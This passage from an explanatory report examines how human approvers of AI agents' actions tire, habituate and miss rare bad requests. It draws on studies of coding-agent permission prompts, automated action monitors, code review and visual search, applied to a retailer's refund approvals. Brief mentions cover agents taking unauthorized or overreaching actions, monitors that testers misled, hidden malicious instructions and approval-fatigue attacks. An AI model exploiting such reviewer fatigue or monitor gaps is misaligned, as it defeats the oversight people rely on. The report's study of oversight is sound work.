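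The drop in the catch rate from 17% to 5% is large, but fatigue did not cause most of the misses. About 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session, so a firm whose approvers never tired would still have a serious problem. Reviewing large refunds would lose the retailer $57 a day at a catch rate of 17% and $158 a day at 5%.

The drop may also be partly due to how the test was run. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomly assigned when each tester saw the dangerous command. If the testers who clicked fastest also got through the most prompts, those who saw the command late may have been careless from the start. A dangerous command is also rarer after 50 harmless ones than after five, and rarity is a separate cause of misses.

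Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to justify a change to it. In a blog post about the announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that people stop reading such prompts but points out that the classifier would still have let 11% of the commands through. He also wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that the new mode resists malicious instructions hidden in what the agent reads.

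Several differences make 13.6% an unreliable estimate for refunds. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had little to lose. Each prompt also interrupted the coding task they were trying to finish, whereas the approver's whole job is checking requests, and she has four minutes for each. On the other hand, the danger was visible in the prompt itself, while a bad refund can look ordinary in the case summary. The decline over a session seems more likely to carry over to refunds than the exact rates.

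### Single prompts and whole plans

Anthropic found that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. Most commands are harmless, so many of these approvals may be correct. But people reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for whole tasks.

Plans may get more attention because there are fewer of them and more depends on each. But a developer can also reject a plan simply because she would rather do the job another way, which is hardly possible with a command that lists some files. The gap is therefore weak evidence that people check plans more carefully for danger, although it does show that the same users are willing to reject what an agent proposes.

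Many users avoid the prompts. About half of those who run Claude Code from the command line have written a rule that lets some commands through without asking, and nearly all of these users have a rule broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. The retailer's approver can't switch off the approval gate, but if the software allows it, she could get much the same relief by approving 20 requests at once.

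Some of the drop in scrutiny reflects a change in how people supervise. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an earlier Anthropic study, in which new users let Claude Code run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had partly replaced approving each step with watching and intervening when needed. A refund approver can't do this, because a refund is a single step and can't be interrupted once the money has gone.

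For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. About a third said they had become less careful over time, and a fifth approved requests by default. The true figures are probably higher, since few people like to admit carelessness.

However, 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. This saved their attention for requests that looked risky, which works well when the command contains the word "delete" but less well for refunds, because a customer who lies will usually try to make the request look routine.

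Salerno and colleagues also warn software makers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. If the approver accepted 50 late returns in a row and the retailer's system responded by refunding late returns without asking her, approvals she gave out of fatigue might become company policy. Mitchell and colleagues raise the possibility, which they have not observed, that a firm that trains its agent on approvals may reward the confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people accept. This would make the next tired person even more likely to accept them.

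### Reviewers over seven months

The testers' sessions can't show what happens over months of approving. The closest evidence on that comes from reviewers of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. A reviewer can approve a pull request, comment on it or send it back for changes.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examines 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI coding agents. The reviews came from open-source projects over about seven months of 2025. The researchers compared the earliest tenth of each person's reviews with the latest tenth.

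| | Earliest tenth | Latest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Sent back for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Reviewers approved more and wrote 22% fewer comments. The change was smaller between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, with approvals rising from 30.1% to 36.8%. Only 52% of reviewers became more approving, while 28% became less so and the rest didn't change.

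Meanwhile, the median time between the submission of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half to 13.5 in the later half. This includes the time the request spent waiting, so the increase doesn't mean that reviewers read more carefully. Yu and colleagues think a growing backlog is the most likely explanation. If an approver at the retailer takes all day to answer because she is behind, a manager could easily mistake the delay for thoroughness.

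### Habituation or better agents

Yu and colleagues favor habituation, in which people react less to something the more often they encounter it. Another possible explanation is that the agents improved. All of them received updates during the study, and if their code got better, reviewers were right to approve more of it. The researchers had no direct measure of code quality and acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

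They rely heavily on the fall in comments to argue that reviewers were inspecting less, and had not merely come to trust the agents more. But a comment often points out a fault, so better code would also attract fewer comments. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most, but we would expect this whether inspection fell or the code improved, since people have less to write when they approve something.

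Another argument is that approvals rose with the number of reviews a person had done, and hardly at all with the date. If better agents were the cause, the date should matter more. This is a good test in principle, but every reviewer's count rises with the date, and half of the reviewers had done 17 reviews or fewer, so the two effects are hard to separate.

The researchers also looked at code written by people in the same projects. Approvals of human pull requests fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approvals of agents' pull requests rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July. So reviewers had not become more lenient about everything. But the same pattern would appear if the agents had improved, so this comparison doesn't favor habituation over improvement as the explanation.

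Some of the trust was deserved. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), a study of the same collection of pull requests, found that projects later reversed 6.1% of the changes written by OpenAI's Codex, about half the rate for human changes. Overall, the five agents' code was also less likely than human code to contain signs of security problems. These findings show that the agents' code was often good, but not that it improved during those months, as the rival explanation requires.

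The differences between agents fit habituation slightly better. Approvals rose most for GitHub's Copilot, by 9.1 percentage points, even though its pull requests drew the most requests for changes. Approvals for Codex rose by only 1.8 points, but that estimate is based on just 51 reviewers, so the true figure could be anything from a moderate fall to a rise as large as Copilot's. Both explanations are probably partly right, but nobody can say how much each contributes.

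If its approver began to approve more requests, the retailer likewise couldn't tell from her approvals alone whether the share of bad requests had fallen. If it had fallen from 2% to 1%, she would be right to relax a little, and the firm should consider reviewing less. Otherwise, the firm would be losing more money to bad requests she approved.

Scrutiny of agents' code has not declined everywhere. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share of agents' pull requests that projects accepted without review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, close to the rate for human pull requests. However, projects accepted agents' pull requests faster than human ones in every month, and a recorded review can be very brief.

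*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) examined a company that had ordered its developers to double their output. The load on each reviewer also doubled, but the company kept accepting about the same share of changes, and the share it later reversed held steady. Pull requests written with AI drew about 9% more human comments than others. However, the company had automated much of its reviewing in the meantime, and many defects never lead to a reversal, so these results don't show that people can absorb twice the work.

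### When more reviews catch less

Turan's simulation, in which reviewing everything let more danger through than reviewing part, gives the reviewer a capacity C. The chance that she catches a dangerous action at her nth review is

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

The reviewer catches everything until she reaches her capacity. Each review after that lowers her reliability by 2 percentage points, until it levels off at 20% after 40 extra reviews.

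Turan applied this to 125 actions by a coding agent, chosen mostly because they were hard to judge. With a capacity of 50, a reviewer who saw every action let 39% of the dangerous ones through. When a model sent her only the riskiest 72% of actions and let the rest run, 22% of the dangerous ones got through, including those she never saw. With a capacity of 25, 57% got through when she reviewed everything and 42% at the best setting.

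No people took part in this simulation. Turan assumed the slope and the floor, and says that the result follows from assuming that reviewers tire. A firm can use the simulation to work out what fatigue of a given strength would cost, but not to find out how strong the fatigue is.

Suppose the retailer has one approver who works a ten-hour day and is reliable for 100 reviews, after which her reliability falls according to Turan's formula. With a $200 threshold, she reviews only the 100 large refunds. Lowering the threshold to $50 adds refunds of $50 to $200, randomly mixed with the large ones, so each review has to be shorter.

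| Reviews per day | Time per review | Value of bad refunds reviewed | Average catch rate | Bad refunds stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 minutes | $840 | 100% | $840 |
| 140 | 4 minutes | $916 | 88% | $809 |
| 200 | 3 minutes | $1,030 | 68% | $698 |
| 400 | 1.5 minutes | $1,410 | 44% | $619 |

At 400 reviews, the reviewer catches every bad request in the first 100, about 59% of those in the next 40 and 20% of those in the remaining 260. She sees many more bad refunds than before, but the total value of those she stops is about $220 lower. Her reviews also take 600 minutes instead of 400, which costs another $100 and leaves her no spare time, so the queue would keep growing.

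The extra reviews do harm only because they cover smaller refunds. If every refund were for $420, each further review would still add to the amount the reviewer stopped, though by less each time. In the mixed queue, $95 refunds use up her attention before many of the $420 ones arrive. If she could review all the $420 refunds first, she would stop $840 of those and about $144 of the $95 ones, but reviewing the 300 smaller refunds would cost $225.

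These results depend heavily on how low her reliability falls. If it never fell below about 44%, reviewing 400 requests would stop as much as reviewing 100. If it never fell below 50%, reviewing 400 would stop $902, but the $62 gain would not cover the extra $100 of her time.

The model also overstates her reliability by assuming that she catches every bad request when fresh and that a 90-second review is as effective as a four-minute one. If she caught only half of the bad requests even when fresh, and her reliability fell in the same proportions, 100 reviews a day would stop $420 in bad requests and 400 would stop about $310. After paying for her time, the retailer would gain $220 a day from 100 reviews and about $10 from 400.

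Attackers can also exploit a high volume of approval requests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work that anticipates attacks meant to cause approval fatigue.

### Fewer and larger decisions

The simplest way to give an approver fewer decisions is to raise the threshold. Grouping requests that depend on the same question also helps. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that agents in general do this by finishing a unit of work and then presenting all the related actions together.

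Suppose 30 customers ask for $420 each because the same part has failed in their espresso machines. Reviewing the requests one at a time would take two hours. The approver could instead spend 20 minutes finding out whether the batch is faulty, and then 30 seconds per request confirming that the customer's machine came from it. That takes 35 minutes, and she has time to call the manufacturer, which no single refund would justify.

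However, a wrong decision about the batch would cost up to $12,600, so a more senior person may need to make it. The individual checks also have to stay, or anyone who has heard about the fault could claim a refund on a working machine.

Cutting the number of prompts isn't enough. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the person had asked for. Some participants approved each action individually. Others first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

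The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the people who used them blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions, compared with about 60% for those who reviewed each action. The people using rules had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", and then usually said yes when the agent asked. They had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in their group.

Eighteen prompts are probably too few to cause much fatigue, so the experiment doesn't show what fewer prompts would do over a long day. But it does suggest that an approver won't automatically spend the time she saves on the remaining requests. Those requests also have to be easier to judge, like the question about the faulty batch and unlike Yan's leftover prompts.

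### Rotation and daily caps

Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers so that nobody reviews too large a share of an agent's work, and rechecking long runs of approvals by one person. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest enforced breaks and shifts. Neither group tested its recommendations.

Rotating approvers helps only if one person can't reliably review all 100 large refunds a day. If she is reliable for only 50, Turan's formula gives her an average catch rate of about 76% over the 100, and she stops $635 of the $840 in bad refunds. Two people reviewing 50 each would stop all $840. The total number of reviews would be the same, so the retailer would need only some time for training and handovers to save the extra $205 a day.

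With enough people, rotation could also make a $50 threshold safe. That threshold still wouldn't be worthwhile, because reviewing all the refunds between $50 and $200 loses money even with perfect checking.

All this assumes that people recover when they do something else. The decline among Anthropic's testers happened within a session, and a night's sleep might undo it. Yu and colleagues found a change that built up over months, so if it was habituation, an afternoon on other work may do little. Mitchell and colleagues suggest moving people between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. An approver could spend one day a week deciding refunds from the order records, without seeing the agent's recommendation, though each case would take longer.

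Rotation can make repeated stories harder to catch, since someone who sees half the requests is less likely to recognize a story she has heard before. The check on long runs also needs care, because when only 2% of requests are bad, even an approver who makes no mistakes would approve any given 50 in a row more than a third of the time.

A daily cap on reviews stops one person from working too far past her capacity, though it matters less than keeping the smaller refunds out of her queue. A cap equal to her capacity is slightly too low. With a capacity of 100, her reliability stays above the break-even rate of about 24% until about the 138th review. On a busy day, having her check 30 extra large refunds with declining attention is therefore better than leaving them unchecked.

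Nobody knows how many requests a refund approver can review carefully in a day. The retailer would have to measure how the share of bad requests she catches changes over the day, and it may find that she does much better in the morning but has no sudden drop later. If managers cap the number of requests she reviews, they also have to decide in advance who takes the rest. If nobody does, she will probably exceed the cap under pressure to clear the queue.

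### Automated first review

The most appealing remedy is to have software check every action and send people only those that look wrong. The two largest tests come from companies that sell coding agents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier account of the classifier, reports that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had done something dangerous that the user had not authorized. Anthropic called this an improvement for people who had switched off the approval prompts, but arguably worse for anyone who had been checking each action carefully.

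OpenAI uses a separate agent to review a coding agent's actions that would otherwise need a person's approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from inside the company, in which 720 of 10,000 actions would have needed that approval. The reviewing agent approved 713 and rejected seven. In four of the seven cases, the coding agent found a safer way to continue, and only three ended with a question to the user. In tests with invented cases, the reviewer stopped 90.3% of actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, but OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead it.

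Anthropic looked at real-world sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found that 6.3% of those with manual approval involved serious harm that the user had not asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. But users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the classifier missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers rejected only six of those. Using both would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943. A person who reviews everything a good automated check has passed will therefore add very little, at least if she is as inattentive as these testers. She can do more by judging the requests it flags.

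Suppose the retailer runs an automated check on all 2,000 daily refunds at a cent each, and it flags 60% of bad requests and 3% of valid ones. The approver would get about 83 requests a day of all sizes, including 24 bad ones. If she caught half of the bad ones, the retailer would save about $634 a day. After spending $186 on the software and her time, it would gain about $450, about twice the $220 it gains when she reviews everything above $200 with the same catch rate. She would also have more reason to look closely, because she would have fewer cases and nearly three in ten would be bad.

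If the check still flagged 3% of valid requests, it would have to flag about 37% of the bad ones to beat the simple $200 threshold. A firm can find out whether it does, because many refunds can be verified later, for instance when the warehouse opens the box. Turan notes that when the facts emerge later, as in bank fraud, it makes sense to measure both the person and the software against them and use whichever predicts better.

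An automated refund check would probably do worse than the coding classifiers. Anthropic's classifier compares the agent's actions with what the user asked for and doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so they can't influence its decision. The retailer could likewise withhold the case summary from its automated check. But the check couldn't use the customer's messages as a standard, as the classifier uses a developer's instructions, because those messages contain the claims that need checking. It would have to rely on the order record and information from the warehouse, and it would miss lies that neither source reveals.

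Rejecting every flagged request would also be a mistake, because even with this fairly accurate check, about 59 of the 83 flagged requests would be valid. Refusing those would cost the retailer about $2,940 a day in lost business, more than the $2,114 it would lose by paying every bad request.

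## Why rare bad requests are missed

With an automated first check, nearly three in ten of the requests the approver sees would be bad, compared with one in fifty when she sees every large refund. The higher rate alone could help her, because people miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. It is separate from the decline over a session, which depends on how long someone has been working.

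### Rare targets in pictures

*Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) drew wide attention to the effect. People searched crowded pictures, somewhat like X-rays of luggage, for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) reported similar results for people looking for a tool among toys, clothes and other objects. They missed 10% of tools when half of the pictures contained one, 19% when 10% did, and 31% when 2% did.

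Trained professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe inserted scans with known cancers into the ordinary work of a breast-screening practice with 14 radiologists. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the scans showed cancer. According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, the radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers, but only 12% of the same cancers in a session where cancer was common. Some of the gap may arise because the second session was a laboratory test, where people may try harder.

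People also seem more likely to miss targets of a kind that rarely appears. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analyzed millions of searches from a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players also had less practice with the rarest items, which may explain part of the difference.

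The retailer's bad requests could be just as varied. If there were ten equally common kinds, each would appear in one request in 500, and an approver who reads 100 large refunds a day would see each kind about once a week.

### Sensitivity and criterion

People could miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare because they get worse at telling targets from everything else, or because they demand more evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. Suppose the approver forms a suspicion score for each request. Scores for valid requests and scores for bad requests each follow a bell curve with the same spread, but bad requests score higher on average. Her sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, and her criterion is the score above which she rejects a request.

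Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, give the standard formulas for calculating both from a person's decisions. For an approver they become:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(wrongful refusal rate)

c = −[z(catch rate) + z(wrongful refusal rate)] / 2

Here z converts a share into standard deviations on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The criterion, c, is measured from the midpoint between the two averages, and a positive value means she is reluctant to reject. An approver who catches 50% of bad requests and refuses 2.3% of valid ones has a d′ of 2 and a c of 1.

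Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a search task with targets in 40% to 60% of trials to one with targets in 1% to 30%. When targets were rare, people adopted a much stricter criterion for reporting them, by about 1.8 standard deviations on average (g = −1.80). Sensitivity did not change reliably. So people seem just as able to recognize a rare target, but they want more evidence before reporting it.

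The shift grew with the gap in prevalence, and it was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Feedback given only after a block of trials seemed to make no difference, but that evidence comes from a single publication. The shift did not differ reliably between professionals and novices.

The direction of the shift looks much more certain than its size, and 1.8 is probably too high an estimate for most workplaces. Shifts were bigger in small studies than in large ones, which can happen when researchers publish only striking results, although Caruso and colleagues think differences in design are the more likely reason. They could also analyze fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons, because the rest lacked data. Experiments also often give feedback after every trial, which few jobs do.

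### How many bad requests should an approver miss?

A strict criterion can be the right response to rare targets. With p as the share of requests that are bad, the cheapest rule is to reject when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a bad request as from a valid one, where

β = [(1 − p) / p] × (cost of a wrongful refusal / cost of a miss)

At the retailer, 2% of requests are bad, so the first part is 98 ÷ 2, or 49. If the approver treats the two errors as equally serious, β is 49, and she rejects only on very strong evidence. If she instead weighs a $420 loss from a wrongful approval against a $60 loss from a wrongful refusal (the earlier $50 in lost business plus $10 to deal with the complaint), β falls to 7.

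To turn β into a catch rate, we need her sensitivity, d′. The best criterion is c = ln β / d′. In the table, we assume a d′ of 2 and apply each criterion to the retailer's 100 large requests a day.

| How she sets her criterion | β | Bad requests caught | Valid requests refused | Daily cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As if half of requests were bad and both errors equally serious | 1 | 84% | 16% | $1,066 |
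| 2% bad, both errors equally serious | 49 | 17% | 0.2% | $705 |
| 2% bad, $420 against $60 | 7 | 51% | 2.4% | $554 |

An approver who used the first criterion would catch the most bad requests but refuse about 16 customers with valid claims every day. Her errors would cost the retailer more than the $840 it would lose by paying every request unread. With the third criterion, she would miss almost half of the bad requests. The retailer should still prefer this, because catching more of them at this level of sensitivity would cost more in wrongful refusals than it saved. After paying $200 for her time, the retailer would be $86 a day better off than with no review.

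The second criterion is the most worrying. It produces the fewest mistakes, so an approver who tries to be right as often as possible will adopt it. She will then miss 83% of the bad requests, and the retailer would be $65 a day better off without her. Her low catch rate wouldn't mean that she was lazy or tired, since she could be reading every case with full attention but weighing the errors wrongly.

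The right criterion also depends on the amount. For a $1,000 refund, β is about 3, and she should catch about 68% of bad requests while refusing 6% of valid ones. For a $210 refund, β is 14, and she should catch 37% of bad requests while refusing 1% of valid ones. An approver who applies one standard of proof to every request will be too lenient with the largest refunds and too strict with the smallest.

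A firm can try to change the reviewer's criterion by telling her what each error costs, or by rewarding her for catching bad requests. Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent found in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) that rewards reduce the low-prevalence effect in visual search. But changing the criterion reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. If better evidence raised her sensitivity from 2 to 3, she would catch 80% of bad requests and refuse only 1.6% of valid ones, and the daily cost of errors would fall from $554 to about $259. Showing her the customer's original email beside the proposal is therefore likely to help more than urging her to be tougher.

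### When people widen their idea of a bad request

Some experiments have found the opposite of the low-prevalence effect. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed people colored dots and asked which were blue. As blue dots became rare, people began to call purple ones blue. When threatening faces became rare, people began to see neutral faces as threatening. This happened even when the researchers warned people about it or paid them to resist it.

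It also affects judgments about text. Undark's *Why Our Brains Constantly Create New Threats* describes another of these experiments, in which volunteers read proposals for scientific studies and decided which were ethical. As clearly unethical proposals became rare, the volunteers began to object to innocuous ones. An approver who did the same would start to treat a missing photo or a curt message as a sign of fraud, and would refuse honest customers.

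Feedback seems to explain much of the conflict. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, had people search for a T among Ls, with targets in 80% or 20% of trials. The 106 people who learned after each trial whether they were right missed more targets when targets were rare. For the 98 who got no feedback, the miss rate did not change reliably, but these people reported more targets that weren't there when targets were rare. Cox suggests that people without feedback who keep answering "no" start to suspect they are missing something.

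Lyu and colleagues found only half of this pattern in a medical task. They asked 25 novices and 21 people with medical training to pick out abnormal white blood cells, which can be a sign of leukemia. When the share of abnormal cells was cut from 50% to 20%, both groups became more reluctant to call a cell abnormal if they were given feedback, though the trained group shifted less. Without feedback, neither group's threshold for calling a cell abnormal changed reliably in either direction.

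### Which effect applies to approvers?

A refund approver will probably become too reluctant to reject requests. She seldom learns of the bad requests she approved, which might widen her idea of a bad request, but there are better reasons to expect reluctance.

One reason the approver misses bad requests is that she knows they are rare. Lyu and colleagues point to earlier studies in which people showed the low-prevalence effect without any feedback, because the researchers had told them the prevalence or they knew it from their work. The radiologists who missed 30% of the inserted cancers also knew that cancers were rare without needing feedback. At the retailer, the approver has seen thousands of ordinary requests, and the agent recommends approval every time.

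Another reason is that the feedback she does get consists mostly of complaints about wrongful refusals. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people need more evidence before they flag something when feedback indicates that most of their errors are false alarms, and these complaints would give her that impression.

Widening is still a risk where there is no clear standard, as when people judge whether a color is blue. It appears less reliably when the right answer is more definite. It is therefore more likely to affect a decision about whether a loyal customer deserves an exception on day 41 than a check of whether an email is about the espresso machine or the grinder. The same approver could miss that an email is about the wrong product and, an hour later, refuse someone whose story seems only a little odd. Neither warnings nor payment stopped the change in Levari and colleagues' experiments,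 so a reminder to be consistent probably won't help much. A short list of borderline requests that she should approve might help, because it would give her fixed cases to compare new ones with, but this is untested.

The risk that a reviewer mistakes valid requests for bad ones may be highest just after a firm changes which requests reach her. If the firm installs software that removes the most obvious frauds and doesn't tell her, she may keep looking for the usual number of bad requests and wrongly flag valid ones.

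### From pictures to documents

In most of this research, people took a few seconds to search a picture for an object. A refund approver has four minutes and has to compare claims, dates and records, so the low-prevalence effect may be weaker or work differently in her job.

The closest test is a simulated clerical job in which each participant handled 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed when they made up only 1%. This shows that the effect can occur when people read text as part of office work. However, each participant at the 1% level saw only about three attacks, so the experiment is weak evidence of what happens over months.

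Other email studies help check the assumed sensitivity of 2. In *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), 30 people each judged 146 emails, and the accuracy figures imply that nearly half were phishing (fraudulent) emails. Participants caught 74.7% of the phishing emails and wrongly flagged 11.2% of the legitimate ones, giving a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.9. An approver with the same error rates would refuse 11 valid requests a day, and her errors would cost about $870, again more than paying every request would.

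*The Geometry of Suspicion*, a 2026 experiment that tracked people's eyes as they looked for phishing, found a lower average d′ of 1.62. With that sensitivity and the right criterion, the retailer's approver would catch only about 35% of bad requests, and reviewing large refunds would lose about $38 a day. A small difference in sensitivity can therefore determine whether the review is worthwhile. People who detected phishing had looked more evenly across the whole message, while those who missed it had focused on a few parts. An approver who always reads the same two lines of the case summary may miss bad requests in a similar way.

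Phishing is an imperfect comparison. Phishing emails often contain visible clues, such as a strange sender address, while the evidence against a refund may be in another system. But an approver can look up an order and ask for a photo. Her sensitivity could therefore be higher or lower than 2, so the retailer would have to measure it.

In face matching, people decide whether two photographs show the same person. The task still uses pictures, but it resembles a routine identity check. Papesh, Heisick and Warner (2018) found that people missed more mismatched faces when these were rare, but only if they got feedback. Lyu and colleagues describe mixed results without feedback. People became readier to report a mismatch in one study, slightly readier in Papesh and colleagues' study, and no readier or less ready in a third. This is further evidence that an approver's errors will depend on what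 she believes about the queue and what she hears about her decisions.

### Haste and wandering attention

A strict criterion may not explain every miss. Fleck and Mitroff suspected that people sometimes notice a rare target but have already pressed the key for "no target" out of habit. They let half of their 20 participants correct the previous answer. Before corrections, this group missed 27% of targets at 2% prevalence, the lowest level. After corrections, it missed 10% of targets at both 2% and 10% prevalence and 4% at 50% prevalence, and the effect of prevalence was no longer significant.

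Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe found in a 2009 paper that people still often missed some kinds of rare target even when they could correct their answers. Correction may also help less in slower reviews, because Fleck and Mitroff's participants answered in under three seconds on average, and a habitual keypress is less likely after a four-minute review. But an approver who clears 20 routine refunds in a few minutes could easily click "approve" just as she notices the wrong date. The retailer could hold each approved payment for five minutes and give her an undo button. The delay would hardly matter to the customer, since a card refund takes days to arrive anyway.

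Another explanation is that people stop paying attention when nothing turns up. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) analyzed data from 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays for a T. The T appeared in either 10% or 50% of the displays. After a quarter of the searches, the program asked whether they had been thinking about the task. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered. Once the researchers accounted for mind wandering, prevalence added little to their predictions of who would miss a target.

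The title is stronger than the paper's conclusion. Dewis and colleagues think that rarity makes minds wander and also has some direct effect, because the models without a direct effect fitted the data only slightly better. The timing of the question about mind wandering is also a problem, because people answered it after the search, when finding a target may have convinced them that they had been concentrating. The results give some reason to suspect this. If boredom caused the difference between the groups, it should have appeared whether or not a display contained a target, but the low-prevalence group reported more mind wandering after displays with a target and not clearly more after displays without one.

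If mind wandering contributes to missed requests, the retailer can't fix it by explaining the consequences of each error, because an approver who isn't thinking about a request isn't applying any criterion to it. She would need more varied work or more bad requests to find.

### Adding known bad requests to the queue

A firm can give a reviewer more bad requests to find by adding seeded cases, which are known bad requests with payment blocked. Airports do something similar. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that software projects images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of real bags and tells screeners at once when they have spotted one. Airports use this mainly to train and monitor staff, but research has found that threat detection rose at airports that adopted it compared with those that had not.

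Becker and colleagues tested whether such cases help people find real targets. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. Adding 50 displays that all contained a target, and showing the students where it was after they answered, raised the share of real targets they found. Scattering the extra displays worked about as well as inserting a block in the middle in which half the displays had targets.

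The second experiment, in which 160 students looked for either a T or an O, is more important for refunds. When every added target was a T, students found more of the real Ts but no more of the real Os, and the same held with the letters reversed. The benefit for each letter grew with its share of the added targets. In a third experiment, eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often in the added displays, which may explain the result.

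So if all the retailer's seeded cases involved missing photos, the approver would probably get better at noticing missing photos but not at noticing an email about the wrong product. She might even get worse at that if she spent her four minutes on photos, though the students did not find significantly fewer of the letters that the researchers had left out. The firm should base its seeded cases on bad requests it has recently discovered, with several versions of each kind, and replace them as new kinds appear, though it can't seed a trick it doesn't know about. Becker and colleagues think that varied examples from one category, such as different weapons, might help people find other members of it, but they did not test this.

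A fourth experiment compared added displays with and without feedback. Students found more of the frequently added letter either way, apparently because they came to expect it more often. The share they found rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. A gain of 8.4 percentage points would save the retailer about $71 a day, enough to pay for 35 extra reviews. Becker and colleagues recommend feedback even though students improved without it, because a student who overlooks an added target and gets no feedback never learns that it was there.

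The best number of seeded cases depends on how the approver weighs her errors. The approver with a d′ of 2 who treats both kinds of error as equally serious catches 17% of bad requests. If the retailer adds 12 seeded cases a day, she sees 14 bad requests for every 98 valid ones, and her β falls from 49 to 7, which is the value the retailer wants. She then catches 51% of the real bad requests. Her errors cost $151 less a day, and the extra reviewing costs $24 a day. The average wait rises from 8 minutes to about 12.

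Now suppose she already weighs the errors correctly. The same 12 cases would push her β down to 1, so she would refuse 16% of valid requests, and the cost of her errors would nearly double to $1,066. These figures assume she takes the seeded queue as a guide to the real one, which she may not if she knows about the seeding. But they show why a firm should watch wrongful refusals as it adds cases, and stop adding them when these refusals rise too far.

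The experiments had mixed results on this side effect. False alarms did not increase in Becker and colleagues' studies, but the task was so easy that there were already hardly any. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies in 2007, including slower responses and pairs of searchers. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also produced more false alarms. In a breast-screening experiment, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016), inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. Reviewing refunds is closer to these harder tasks than to finding a T, so the retailer can expect some extra refusals.

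Feedback on seeded cases should be immediate and brief. Companies send employees fake phishing emails and show a training page to those who fall for them, but UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity training programs don’t prevent employees from falling for phishing scams* reports that most people don't engage with the material. An approver has more reason to pay attention, since checking requests is her job. Even so, a line on the approval screen such as "this email was about a different order" seems more likely to work than a link to a course.

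The firm should be more careful with feedback on ordinary requests. Telling an approver after each approval that the request was valid would remind her dozens of times a day how rare bad ones are, and in the search experiments that kind of feedback made the low-prevalence effect larger. The firm also shouldn't tell her she missed more bad requests than she did. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammography experiment in which such false feedback reversed the effect and made people too ready to report cancer. An approver who received it would refuse more honest customers, and if she found out it was false, she would have good reason to distrust the firm's feedback.

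## What manager overrides and maker-checker controls teach

Shops and banks required a second person to approve payments long before AI agents handled refunds. Banks call this maker-checker. The maker proposes a transaction, and it goes through only if a different party, the checker, approves it. At the retailer's approval gate, the agent is the maker and the approver is the checker.

### The manager's code and the bank payment

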